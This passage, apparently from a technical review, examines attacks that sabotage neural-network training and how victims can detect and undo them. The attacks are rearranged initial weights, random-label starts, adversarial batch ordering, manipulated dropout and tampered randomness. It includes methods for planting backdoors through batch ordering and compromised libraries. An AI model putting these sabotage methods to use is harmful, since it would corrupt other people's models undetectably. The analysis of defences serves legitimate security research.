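In the soft knockout, Eve makes the block of low values smaller than half of each matrix. A parameter r sets the block's share. With r = 0.2, the lowest 20% of the weights go into the top fifth of the first matrix's rows and the last fifth of the second matrix's columns. Eve hopes that some second-layer neurons will then have positive sums for some images.

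This gave the attacker very little control. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, every fully connected network failed completely when r was above 0.3. At r = 0.2, most reached normal accuracy but took longer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that a network recovers as soon as it has some chance to update its weights.

The block statistics suggest why the change is so abrupt. These networks had 392 neurons in the first hidden layer and 49 in the second. A rough estimate, which treats all active first-layer neurons as equally active, puts a typical second-layer sum about 3.7 standard deviations below zero at r = 0.25. Fewer than one network in a hundred then keeps even one live neuron in that layer. At r = 0.2, the distance is 2.2 standard deviations, and about half the networks keep at least one. A small change in r can therefore determine whether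 the whole layer is dead, and hardly any value of r reliably leaves it partly active.

For the shift attack, Eve goes back to the half-and-half split and shifts the columns of the second matrix by s positions, wrapping around at the end, so that s of the always-active neurons line up with positive weights. The algorithm in the dissertation shifts the rows of the first matrix instead, which has the same effect for two layers. According to the group, s equals the number of active neurons in a fully connected network, so Eve can directly choose how much capacity Alice gets.

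The published algorithm doesn't seem to achieve this in the paper's networks. Half of the 392 first-layer neurons, or 196, are active. With s = 8, every second-layer neuron would receive 8 positive contributions and 188 negative ones of similar size, so its sum would still be far below zero and the layer would stay dead. The attacked networks did learn, so the code probably differs from the printed steps. It may reverse the pattern for s second-layer neurons, which would leave exactly s of them active. Checking this first would help anyone who wants to repeat the experiment.

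Convolutional networks need a different arrangement. Their layers consist of filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across the image. Each filter produces one output image, called a channel. Eve puts the low values in half of the first layer's filters, which silences half the channels. In the second layer, she gives every filter positive weights for the silent channels and negative weights for the active ones. She can then apply the shift to as many second-layer filters as she likes and leave the rest silent.

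### What happened in training

The main experiments used the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The group trained fully connected networks for 300 epochs on the first two and LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. All the networks used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. For every setting, the group trained 50 networks with different random seeds and compared them with 50 untouched networks that used the same seeds.

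| Dataset and network | Shift setting | Normal test accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4 or 8 | over 98% | about 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 4 or 8 | over 90% | about 50% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 8, in one filter | about 65% | about 43% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 8, in sixteen filters | about 65% | about 50% |

These are typical values for the best accuracy a network reached during training. They are roughly what Eve wants, since a network with 50% accuracy on a ten-class task is clearly learning something. On Fashion-MNIST, the shift also delayed the best result by around 50 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the best result mostly came earlier than usual, so the attack doesn't reliably waste Alice's time.

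Eve has only a narrow range of shifts to choose from. Ten active neurons were enough for normal accuracy on MNIST, and twelve on Fashion-MNIST, so a somewhat larger shift would have done no harm. With a shift of 4, several MNIST networks never did better than guessing, and most CIFAR-10 networks failed. Eve doesn't know the task, and although she may be able to silence neurons without knowing it, to do a plausible amount of damage she has to at least guess how hard it is, because the right shift depends on the difficulty. Grosse and colleagues reasonably suggest that she could judge this from the size of Alice's network, but they didn't test such a rule on new tasks.

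Some of the untouched networks also reached only 60% or 80% accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which is surprising for such easy datasets. The networks were apparently sensitive to their starting weights even without Eve's interference. This makes it harder to know how large the drop would be in a more robust design, though it doesn't explain a drop to 50% across many seeds.

The soft knockout harmed LeNet more than it harmed the fully connected networks. With r = 0.2 in every second layer and 0.5 in the others, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 50%. Many networks reached their best accuracy near the start of training and then got worse, which Alice might well find suspicious.

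For networks with few inputs, the group went back to Grosse's original optimizer, which searches for weights that minimize the network's outputs while keeping the overall size of each matrix fixed. The search took less than a second and can use uniform random numbers in place of Alice's data. On the credit data and a spam-filtering dataset, the networks either failed completely or reached normal accuracy more slowly, so Eve again had no useful middle setting.

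### The kind of damage

The attack does its damage by reducing the network's capacity. A fully connected network that has to pass all its information through four or eight neurons can't memorize its training set, so its training accuracy is low along with its test accuracy. Grosse reports that the two generally did not diverge under the attack, and shows this with training and test loss curves for Fashion-MNIST at a shift of 4. She published such curves for only a few settings, but they are consistent with reduced capacity rather than overfitting, which would have brought the training loss close to zero.

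The revised paper also concludes that the threat "goes far beyond previously known attacks that induced overfitting". The results in the two papers do not show that the shift attack reduces accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 lost 28.8 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments, while LeNet lost about 15 or 22 points under the shift attack, depending on the number of shifted filters. The shift attack caused losses of more than 40 points only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which Liu's group did not use, and the worst loss in Liu's experiments was also about 40 points, on CIFAR-100. The networks differ as well, so neither attack is clearly worse.

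A better argument for the claim would be that capacity loss is harder to repair. Ordinary regularization removed the harm in Liu's experiments, but it may not revive silent neurons. The Saarbrücken group doesn't report any runs with weight decay or data augmentation, so this argument is based only on the mechanism.

### What the appendices cover

The revised paper claims that the choice of initializer, optimizer, learning rate or activation function does not protect Alice. The evidence for these four claims varies.

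The evidence is strongest that the attack also works with a different initializer. With a shift of 8 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with Glorot initialization were also vulnerable. Glorot initialization sets the size of the random weights slightly differently from He initialization.

Grosse and colleagues compared plain SGD with Adam only on the small credit and spam networks under the numerical search. They extended their conclusion about the optimizer to the shift attack by arguing that no optimizer can learn from a gradient of zero. This argument holds for neurons that are silent on every image, but it is weaker for a partly active network, where a large step early in training could change a silent neuron's inputs enough to activate it.

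Across four learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.01, the best accuracy on MNIST with a shift of 4 was about 55%, compared with 99% for an untouched network. Higher learning rates also made more networks fail completely.

The claim about activation functions needs the most qualification. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and never has a slope of exactly zero, so moving negative weights into blocks does not cut off the gradient. The group therefore used another attack on sigmoid networks, which makes nearly all the weights tiny and adds a few large ones to restore the mean and variance. It kept accuracy on MNIST slightly below 70%, but it replaces the weights instead of rearranging them, and a histogram of the weights would reveal it immediately. The experiments do not include leaky ReLU, a common alternative that keeps a small slope for negative inputs and would let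 some gradient through Eve's blocks.

None of the networks had batch normalization or skip connections, although both were standard in image classifiers by 2019. Batch normalization usually comes just before the ReLU and subtracts each neuron's average over the batch, so a neuron whose sums are all far below zero would still be active on some images. A skip connection lets the signal and the gradient bypass a dead layer. The results therefore apply to plain, fairly old designs, and the losses might not be the same for a ResNet.

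### Whether Alice would notice

To find out how a puzzled user would react, Grosse searched two question-and-answer websites for programmers in November 2019 and January 2020, using phrases such as "neural networks low accuracy". She sorted the relevant questions by symptom. In 115 of them, both training and test accuracy were low, as they would be for Alice. The replies mostly suggested looking for a bug (32.2% of questions), checking or adding data (31.3%), or changing the model or its initializer (30.4%). Only four questions received advice that could have exposed the attack. In three of those, the network wasn't learning at all, which Eve tries to avoid. In the fourth, a reply recommended checking the gradient calculation.

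At least one of the published counts is wrong. Grosse examined 332 posts and excluded 210, which leaves 122, but her three groups of relevant questions add up to 159. The percentages may still be about right.

The study also gives some reason to think that Alice would find the problem. One of the replies that Grosse sets aside advises users to look for layers whose activations are "either all 0, or all nonzero", which is a good description of what Eve's blocks produce. That reply had a rating of 167, while the others she lists scored 0 or 1. The person who asked had a network that wasn't learning at all, but a user whose network reaches 50% accuracy could follow the same advice.

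Grosse is surely right that few users suspect their initial weights. Researchers have also been slow to study them. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) examines how initial weights affect a network's resistance to manipulated inputs, and it still describes the subject as under-explored.

If Alice suspects something, she can easily detect the attack. Grosse and colleagues show that plotting the weight matrix as an image clearly reveals the blocks, and that pictures of the filter outputs do the same for a convolutional network. They point out that people rarely look at full weight matrices, partly because saving them throughout training takes a lot of storage, but Alice needs to look only once, before the first training step.

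She doesn't need a plot, because the mean of each row is enough. In an untampered matrix with 784 weights per row, a row mean has a standard error of σ/√784, or σ/28. In Eve's half-and-half matrix, the upper rows have a mean of about −0.80σ, which is 0.80 × 28 ≈ 22 standard errors below zero, and the lower rows are equally far above it, well beyond what an untampered matrix would produce. The overall mean and variance look normal only because the two halves balance out.

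Eve sorts the second matrix by column, so Alice has to check the column means as well. With 49 second-layer neurons, each column has 49 weights, and its mean is about 5.6 standard errors from zero. It would be rare for even one of the 392 column means to be more than 4 standard errors from zero by chance.

Eve could try to hide by making the row means less extreme, but she needs the negative mean that Alice could detect to silence the neuron. Suppose the pixels vary independently and their standard deviation equals their mean. A row mean that is z standard errors below zero then puts the neuron's sum z standard deviations below zero. With z = 4, the neuron would still be silent on nearly every image. A single such row might not attract attention, but hundreds would if Alice looked at the distribution of row means. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so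 Eve would probably need a larger margin.

The group also makes a weaker argument for stealth, that the rearranged matrix could have come up by chance. The probability is 1 in 12,870 for a 4 × 4 matrix split half and half, and less than 1 in 10^92,000 for the 392 × 784 matrix in the MNIST experiments. If Alice checks for such an arrangement, finding one would be very strong evidence of tampering.

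Alice can undo the attack by randomly shuffling the weights within each matrix before training. The original weights were independent draws from one distribution, so every order was equally likely, and a random shuffle makes the matrix statistically the same as one that was never tampered with. Shuffling does no harm if nobody has attacked her, so she can do it every time. She should use a shuffling routine from outside the suspect library, since Eve could have altered the library's own routine too. Grosse says in her dissertation that the attack is easy to defeat once the user knows about it, and contrasts it with other attacks on machine learning, for which no satisfactory defence exists.

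## When training recovers from a bad start, and when it does not (2020 to 2026)

A user who suspects nothing has no reason to shuffle her weights, so only ordinary training can remove the harm. Weights trained on random labels still get gradients, unlike silenced ReLU neurons, but the harm persists under plain SGD. A model with only two weights shows how traces of the initial weights can remain after successful training.

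### What the training data cannot correct

The model multiplies an input (x₁, x₂) by its weights (w₁, w₂) and adds the results. Its only training example is x = (1, 0), with the correct answer y = 1, and its weights start at (0, 5). The prediction for this example is w₁, whatever w₂ is. With the loss ½(w₁ − 1)², the gradient is (w₁ − 1, 0), so gradient descent raises w₁ from 0 to 1 and never changes w₂. Training ends at (1, 5) with a loss of zero.

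Statisticians call such a problem underdetermined, because many weights fit the data equally well. If the correct answer is always x₁, the new input (1, 1) should give 1, but the trained model predicts 6. Training from (0, 0) would also have reached a training loss of zero, but with weights (1, 0), which give the right prediction.

The leftover 5 does no harm if the second number is 0 in every new input too. *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features* (2024) reports a similar case in small neural networks. Networks pre-trained on noisy labels learned different decision boundaries from networks trained the ordinary way, but all of them classified every training and test example correctly. A bad start can therefore change what a network learns without lowering its test accuracy.

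Weight decay removes the leftover because it shrinks every weight, including those that the data never affects. With Liu and colleagues' learning rate of 0.1 and penalty of 0.0005, w₂ shrinks from 5 to 0.27 in 150 epochs, and the prediction for (1, 1) falls from 6 to about 1.27. Their schedule then cuts the learning rate to 0.01 and later to 0.001, and w₂ only falls to 0.21 over the next 200 epochs, so nearly all of the shrinking happens while the learning rate is high.

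Data augmentation can have the same effect. Suppose the example's second number is drawn at random each time it comes up, with mean 0 and variance s². The average loss becomes ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½s²w₂², which penalizes w₂ just as weight decay does. With s = 0.1, the pull on w₂ is 20 times as strong as in the weight-decay example.

The two-weight model illustrates the effect but does not prove it for deep networks. In a deep network, the gradient of each weight depends on the other weights, so the data may begin to correct a direction it didn't affect earlier in training. Momentum accumulates past gradients, and w₂ has none, so the model also can't explain why momentum alone repaired nearly all the damage to Liu's ResNet18.

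### Random labels that help

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Hartmut Maennel and six colleagues at Google report that pre-training on random labels very often speeds up later training and rarely slows it down. They base this on 3,120 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with varied settings, some from random weights and some after this pre-training. This seems to contradict Liu's result, but the two groups set up their experiments differently.

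| | Liu and colleagues | Maennel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the second stage | Same as in the first | Different ones from the same dataset |
| Final layer | Kept | Replaced with random weights |
| Size of the weights | Left as it was | Reset to its initial value, except in ResNet18 |
| Second-stage training | Plain SGD, or with added techniques | Momentum, without augmentation or weight decay |
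| Main result | Final test accuracy | Speed of training |

The last row resolves much of the conflict by showing that a start can speed up training and still produce a worse model. In their opening example, Maennel's group trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 other images with correct labels. The second stage went faster than usual when the random labels came from 5 classes. It went slower when they came from 50 classes and the group also changed the initial weight scale and a few other settings. In both cases the final test accuracy was lower than from a random start. The group mentions the lower accuracy but does not investigate it.

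However, in one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, several VGG16 networks that kept only the first pre-trained layer ended with higher test accuracy than networks trained from scratch. A second set, with a wider range of settings, did not show this improvement.

Maennel and colleagues attribute the faster training to changes in the early layers. A first-layer filter typically processes a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so patches vary a lot in some combinations of these numbers and very little in others. After training on random labels, the filters vary along the same combinations as the patches. The group proved this for normally distributed inputs and found approximately the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The pattern depends only on the images, so the labels can be random.

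To test the explanation, they replaced the learned filters with new random ones that had the same pattern of variation. A small convolutional network trained at almost the same speed with these as with the pre-trained filters. They then calculated starting filters for three layers directly from the images, without random-label training. After 1,000 updates on correct labels, the network had 68% training accuracy and 56% test accuracy, compared with 58% and 53% from an ordinary random start.

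Pre-training can do harm in the later layers. Neurons there come to respond to only a few images each, and when the labels change, their activity can drop abruptly and never recover, leaving the network with less capacity for the new task. Making the layer wider reduced the harm in a small network, probably because enough active neurons remained. Lost capacity is unlikely to be the main cause of the harm Liu measured, since Liu's networks reached 100% training accuracy as quickly as usual.

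Several of the other differences should also make the harm smaller in Maennel's experiments. Because the images are new, the network has not memorized wrong answers for the examples it now has to learn. Replacing the final layer discards the weights that turned features into random classes. Maennel's networks also always trained with momentum, which had removed nearly all the damage in Liu's main test. Changing these settings one at a time would show how much each matters.

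Kavya Ravichandran, Yatin Dandi, Stefani Karp and Francesca Mignacco addressed this conflict in 2023. In their workshop abstract, *Learning from setbacks*, they propose to reproduce the harm in models simple enough to analyse. They list several possible causes, including the quality of the features that the network learned from random labels and complex structure in the data. The abstract does not report which of these hypotheses held up.

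Later experiments support Liu's finding that a bad start does harm under plain SGD. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) trained a two-layer network on 20,000 MNIST images, first with random labels for a varying number of epochs and then with correct labels for 200. The longer the first stage, the higher the final test error. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) used the same method to produce poor models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier.

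Regularization also helped in adversarial training, where networks are trained on images with small changes designed to fool them, which makes the networks harder to fool later. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), a random-label start could lower accuracy with plain SGD, but when training used augmentation, weight decay and momentum, networks with and without that start reached nearly the same test accuracy.

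### Noise and step size

Noise can also help training recover. Damian and colleagues tested this with label noise, flipping a new random set of labels in each epoch. A label that is wrong in one epoch is usually right in the next, so the network can't simply memorize the errors.

One of their two starts follows Liu's recipe, with an extra step. They trained ResNet18 for 300 epochs on ten randomly labelled copies of each CIFAR-10 image, then for 1,000 epochs on the correct labels. The resulting network fit the training set but had only 48% test accuracy. The label-noise runs began from this network, so these runs tested whether SGD could leave a poor solution it had already reached.

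With a 20% chance of flipping each label, SGD came within one percentage point of the test accuracy it reached from a random start. From the other start, a network trained on the whole dataset at once that had 76% test accuracy, it matched the accuracy from a random start. Neither recovery used augmentation or weight decay. However, these runs took 1,000 epochs, and few users would add wrong labels to their data without a reason.

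A second two-weight model shows how noise can remove traces of a start. This one has a single input, always 1, which it multiplies first by a and then by b, so it predicts ab. If the correct answer is 1, the weights (1, 1) and (5, 0.2) both fit perfectly. Let r be the prediction minus the label, and let η be the learning rate. One SGD step changes the weights to

new a = a − ηrb

new b = b − ηra

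Squaring and subtracting gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²)

The quantity a² − b² measures how unequal the two weights are. It shrinks only when there is an error, so once the model fits its example, the error r is zero and the imbalance stays. Label noise keeps producing errors, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. If the errors are about 1 in size, a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the imbalance to 5% of its initial value in about 30,000 steps. A rate of 0.02 takes only about 7,500, because the fraction removed at each step is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

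The noise pushes the weights towards (1, 1), which is a flatter solution. At (5, 0.2), raising b by 0.01 changes the prediction by 0.05, while at (1, 1) it changes the prediction by only 0.01. Damian's group proved a much more general version of this. Under certain smoothness conditions, label-noise SGD behaves as if the loss included a penalty on sharply curved solutions. The strength of the penalty is

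λ = ησ²/B

where σ measures the noise and B is the batch size. Larger learning rates and smaller batches therefore strengthen the effect, and the usual momentum setting of 0.9 makes it ten times as strong. The theorem does not guarantee good test accuracy, but in the experiments test accuracy rose as the solutions became flatter.

Label noise would not help in the first example, where the weights ended at (1, 5). Because x = (1, 0), the gradient changes only w₁ whatever the label is, so w₂ stays at 5. Noise can erase some effects of the starting weights, but removing others requires weight decay or different data.

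Ordinary SGD already has some noise because each batch contains different examples. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) argues that in the models it analyses, this noise eventually removes the influence of irrelevant inputs, regardless of the initial weights. The effect is faster with a larger learning rate or smaller batches, and gradient descent on the full dataset lacks it unless the user adds regularization. Liu's results show that this effect can be far too weak at normal settings, since plain SGD with small batches stayed close to the bad start for 350 epochs.

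Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual schedule, or a very large learning rate for a few iterations, could free plain SGD from a bad start, but they used standard schedules to isolate the effect of regularization. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) gives some support to the idea that a larger learning rate could help. It found that raising the effective learning rate again, meaning the size of the updates relative to the weights, can restore much of a network's ability to learn useful features. Its experiments used data that changes during training, not sabotaged weights, so they don't show how large a rate a user would need to recover from an attack.

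### Honest starts that do harm

Starting weights can lower test accuracy even when all the training labels are correct. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) considered companies that regularly receive new data. Such a company would like to continue training from its previous weights, which is called a warm start, because starting again from random weights takes much longer.

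The basic experiment splits the training data into two random halves. One network gets a warm start by training on the first half until it stops improving, then trains on both halves together. A second network trains on all the data from random weights. For ResNet18 with Adam, the warm start reduced test accuracy from 78.0% to 74.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.4% to 35.0% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it made almost no difference (93.6% without it and 93.5% with it).

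A few epochs on the first half were enough to cause harm. When Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time and continued training from the previous weights each time, the gap grew as more data arrived. As with Liu's random-label start, the harm did not show up in training accuracy.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier, was barely affected. Ash and Adams point out that its loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss in the (1, 5) example is also convex, but the effect of the starting weights persisted there. The difference is probably that CIFAR-10 provides tens of thousands of images for a linear model with 3,072 inputs, so training corrects the weights in most directions.

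Regularization was less effective here than in Liu's experiments. Ash and Adams tried adding weight decay, penalizing overconfident predictions, and training on images altered to fool the network. All three helped, but networks that started from random weights and used the same regularization still did better.

The learning rate may explain part of this. Ash and Adams mostly used 0.001, a hundredth of Liu's initial rate. At that rate, the same penalty of 0.0005 would leave 97% of the unwanted weight in the (1, 5) example after 150 epochs, compared with 5% at Liu's rate. The comparison is rough because Ash and Adams tested several penalties, but it shows why weight decay may not erase a bad start. Ash and Adams also used no data augmentation.

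They searched for settings that would close the gap, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and batches of 16 to 128 images. Some warm-started networks matched the randomly started ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. These networks seem to have recovered by forgetting the first round of training. That is useful to the victim of a bad start, but it defeats the purpose of an ordinary warm start.

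Ash and Adams's own remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes each weight θ once before the new round of training:

new θ = λθ + a small random number

In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or normalization, multiplying every weight by λ, which is between 0 and 1, multiplies the outputs by λᴸ. The highest-scoring class stays the same, but the network becomes less confident. In a warm start, examples the network already fits give very small gradients, while new examples give large ones. Shrinking the weights raises the loss on the old examples, which brings the two sets of gradients closer in size. With λ = 0.6, networks that received CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images matched the accuracy of randomly initialized networks and trained much faster.

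A user could apply the same step to weights she doesn't trust, with almost no extra computation. It would reduce the leftover 5 in the first example to 3, but not eliminate it. The method is designed to preserve what the network has learned, which after an attack includes what she wants to remove. Its success with benign warm starts is therefore weak evidence that it would work against random-label weights.

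### Loss of plasticity

Researchers now treat warm starts as one case of a wider problem, loss of plasticity, in which a trained network becomes worse at learning something new. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* distinguishes two forms of this problem, one in which the network becomes unable to fit the new training data and another in which it fits the data but does badly on unseen examples. The first resembles capacity loss and the second resembles overfitting, although neither involves an attack here.

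*FIRE* (2026) lists warning signs from earlier studies, including inactive neurons, growing weights, and features that become too similar to one another. It also lists small pre-training datasets and noisy labels as possible causes of poor results on new examples. Liu's result therefore looks less isolated, since wrong labels are one of several kinds of early training that can affect what a network learns later.

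A test that closely resembles Liu's first stage has a network learn random labels for a set of images, then new random labels for the same images, and so on through many tasks. This is the most common test in research on loss of plasticity, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026). A network can't generalize from random labels, so *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports only training accuracy for this test. A network could do well on every task and still end up with the problem Liu found, which appears in test accuracy after a return to correct labels.

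*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* also uses tests with meaningful labels, such as CIFAR-100 with class labels shuffled between tasks, and measures accuracy on held-out images. Its method, which keeps layers from stretching signals in some directions and shrinking them in others, helped in both kinds of test. This is encouraging for recovery in general, but unlike Liu's random labels, shuffled class labels still group the images correctly.

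Evidence on transformers, the networks behind modern language models, is scarcer. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* adapts the random-label test to text by having a transformer memorize arbitrary pairs of sequences. Because the task is simple, the paper deliberately limits the transformer's size in order to study the loss of plasticity. Like the image version, the test measures whether the network can keep fitting new data.

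*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes the limits of earlier work on language models. In 2025, Farias and Jozefiak found severe loss of plasticity in a GPT-style model, but the model had fewer than a million parameters and trained on synthetic text. Another evaluation covered only eight tasks, which may be too few for the problem to appear. The most comprehensive study, by Springer and colleagues in 2025, examined how very long pre-training affects later tasks, not how plasticity loss develops over a sequence of tasks. The 2026 paper therefore studies continual learning with realistic natural-language text.

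None of these experiments runs Liu's test on a transformer, and image classifiers are a poor guide to what the result would be. Language models usually train with weight decay and Adam-type optimizers, which might help them recover. But large ones are often trained on most of their text only once, so there are fewer repeated passes to correct a bad start.

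## Interfering while training runs: random numbers, submitted updates and hardware faults (2020 to 2026)

An attacker who can interfere during training can repeat the damage at every step, instead of relying on bad starting weights to survive later training. The attacker can do this without altering any training examples or labels, by controlling the random choices in SGD, submitting false updates or exploiting hardware faults. Random choices affect the weights only through the updates that SGD computes, whereas a participant who submits updates directly chooses part of the weight change. A hardware fault can corrupt either an update or a stored weight.

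### The order of the examples

SGD gives slightly different results when the same batches arrive in a different order, because each gradient depends on the weights left by the previous step. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and trains on two batches, A and B, whose gradients are w − 1 and 3(w + 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, batch A moves w to 0.1 and batch B then moves it to −0.23. In the opposite order, w goes to −0.3 and then to −0.17.

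Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general formula. After one epoch of N batches, the weights are approximately

θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼ ∇Lₖ(θ₁)

where θ₁ is the starting point, η is the learning rate, Lⱼ is the loss on batch j and Hⱼ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first sum is the same in every order. The second depends on which batches come earlier. In the example, the first sum takes w to −0.2, and the order adds or subtracts 0.03. Doubling the learning rate would quadruple the effect of the order.

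The second sum takes a lot of computation for a large network, so the attack sorts the data by loss instead. An attacker who can't read the victim's model trains a smaller one on the same batches and uses its losses. During the first epoch, the attacker only records the data. From the second epoch on, the attacker gives the victim the data sorted from low loss to high, from high to low, or alternating between the two. The attack code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage system or the software that loads the batches.

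In one version, called batch reordering, the attacker changes the order of the batches but not their contents. In another, batch reshuffling, the attacker regroups the examples, so a batch might contain only easy ones. Reshuffling is more harmful because the gradient of such a batch can differ greatly from the gradient of the whole dataset. The table gives test accuracy with batches of 32 examples, and the ranges cover four ways of sorting.

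| Dataset and network | No attack | Batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews (news articles), small text network | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

When the attack reordered batches, both image classifiers reached training accuracy above 99%, so they overfitted. When it regrouped examples, ResNet18 performed best in the first epoch, before the attack began, and then fell to about the level of guessing. Shumailov and colleagues report the same for CIFAR-100, but they list training accuracy between 96% and 99.9%, which seems too high for a first epoch.

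The reordering attack probably did most of its harm by switching off data augmentation, not by changing the order. It replayed the batches it had recorded in the first epoch, including their random crops and rotations, so the model saw the same augmented images in every epoch. In a second set of experiments, the attacker drew fresh batches with fresh augmentation in every epoch, and reordering lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues' ResNet18 lost 8.6 points when they trained it without augmentation and with no attacker. Reordering barely affected the models trained on news articles, which had no crops or rotations.

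Regrouping still lowered accuracy when the data was fresh, by 55 to 80 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 to 62 on CIFAR-100. The attack needs a sufficiently high learning rate, and the CIFAR-10 runs used Adam with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times its default. The damage could be smaller at more typical settings.

A short attack can also have a lasting effect. Shumailov's group attacked only the tenth epoch and trained normally afterwards. When the attack sorted batches from low loss to high, accuracy was still 3 points lower at epoch 100. Image results varied by 1 to 3 points between runs, so the lasting effect is less certain than the initial drop.

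Attackers can plant a backdoor with genuine images by choosing batches whose gradient resembles that of images with a trigger. When the attacker had access to the model, this made a VGG16 assign 91% of triggered images to the attacker's class, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoned data. The trigger was large, covering 30% of the image. When the attacker had only a substitute model, the success rate was 56%.

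Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to silence ReLU neurons, as Grosse did by rearranging weights, but they used the order of the training examples. Their attack builds a short sequence of examples to place at the start of training. At each position, it tries thousands of candidates and keeps the one that makes the sum of a chosen layer's weights smallest. Lower weights make a neuron's weighted sum of inputs more likely to be negative, which silences the neuron.

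A sequence of 100 examples reduced MNIST accuracy after five epochs only from 95.93% to 95.04%, while Grosse's rearrangement reduced it to about 50%. Li's group ran each condition once, and 20 chosen examples did more harm than 50, so chance may explain much of the difference. As printed, the search algorithm also needs about 25 million single-example updates to choose the 100 examples, while the attacked training processes only 300,000 examples in total.

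An unusual order of training examples can also help. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on arithmetic with remainders and got 99.5% test accuracy by repeating a fixed order every epoch, compared with 0.30% when the same examples were reshuffled each epoch. A deliberately bad order prevented learning entirely, but ordinary shuffling also nearly failed, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much an attacker could harm training that normally works.

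### Which neurons dropout switches off

Dropout sets a randomly chosen share of a layer's outputs, usually half, to zero at each training step and scales up the rest. A zeroed output passes back no gradient. After training, all the neurons stay on. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) considers an attacker who can only choose which outputs to drop. The share of zeros and the scaling stay correct, and the attacker never writes to the weights.

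A crude version always dropped all the outputs for the first half of each batch, which reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 82.8% to 79.4%. The group then designed more harmful attacks, all on the last dropout layer.

The min activation attack drops the largest outputs. Averaged over five runs, test accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.1% on MNIST, from 82.8% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 60.9% to 1.0% on CIFAR-100, all about the level of random guessing. The attack needs a high dropout rate, because at lower rates enough of the signal gets through for the network to recover. On CIFAR-100, the network recovered only when the rate was down to 10%.

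Yuan and colleagues conclude that the networks learned nothing, because the loss on held-out images never fell. But the networks may have learned to classify images without their strongest neurons, and failed only when those neurons came back on. This happens because dropout is off during such tests, and training has hardly adjusted these neurons' outgoing weights. Measuring accuracy with the attacked dropout left on would show which explanation is right.

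The sample dropping attack removes one class by zeroing every output for its images. The final layer receives only zeros for these images, so only that layer's biases can learn from them. The attacker has to know the labels, and the class must make up a smaller share of the data than the dropout rate. On CIFAR-100, the network never recognized the target class afterwards, but overall accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 59.7% because the class is one of a hundred. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy fell by 8.4 points, which is easier to notice.

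The subtler neuron separation attack sets aside 10% of the layer's neurons and drops them for every image except a few from the target class, about six over the whole training run on CIFAR-10. These neurons learn to push the network's output toward the target class, and training on other images doesn't correct this. When dropout is switched off, they push the output toward that class for every image.

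The attack lowers precision, the share of images assigned to a class that really belong to it. On CIFAR-100, the target class's precision fell from 81.7% to 47.1%, while overall accuracy was 61.2%, slightly above the normal average. These figures compare the best of five attacked runs with the average of five normal ones. The paper's justification is that an attacker can train several times and deliver the most convenient result. On MNIST, precision fell by only 2.3 points.

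Chance is a weak explanation for such attacks, although Yuan's group argues that they are deniable because honest dropout could have chosen the same neurons. Grosse's group made a similarly weak argument about rearranged weights. Honest dropout at a rate of one half would drop a particular neuron for all 128 images in a batch about once in 3 × 10³⁸ batches. The neuron separation attack does this to a tenth of the layer's neurons in almost every batch.

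Recording every dropped output may take too many resources, as the paper says, but a user would need only one batch to find this pattern. In the paper's scenario, the victim already logs the inputs and outputs of core operations. If those logs include the dropout layer, they probably contain the evidence.

### Checking the random numbers

Batch order and dropout both depend on random numbers, so protecting the source of those numbers could defend against attacks on either. Prabhu and colleagues divide attacks on randomness by target: the seed, a library that the machine learning framework depends on, or the framework itself. In each case, the attacker can exploit an existing weakness or tamper with the software before it reaches the user. An attacker who controls the seed can lower accuracy or weaken privacy and fairness. One who controls a library or the framework can also plant backdoors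 or falsify measures of robustness.

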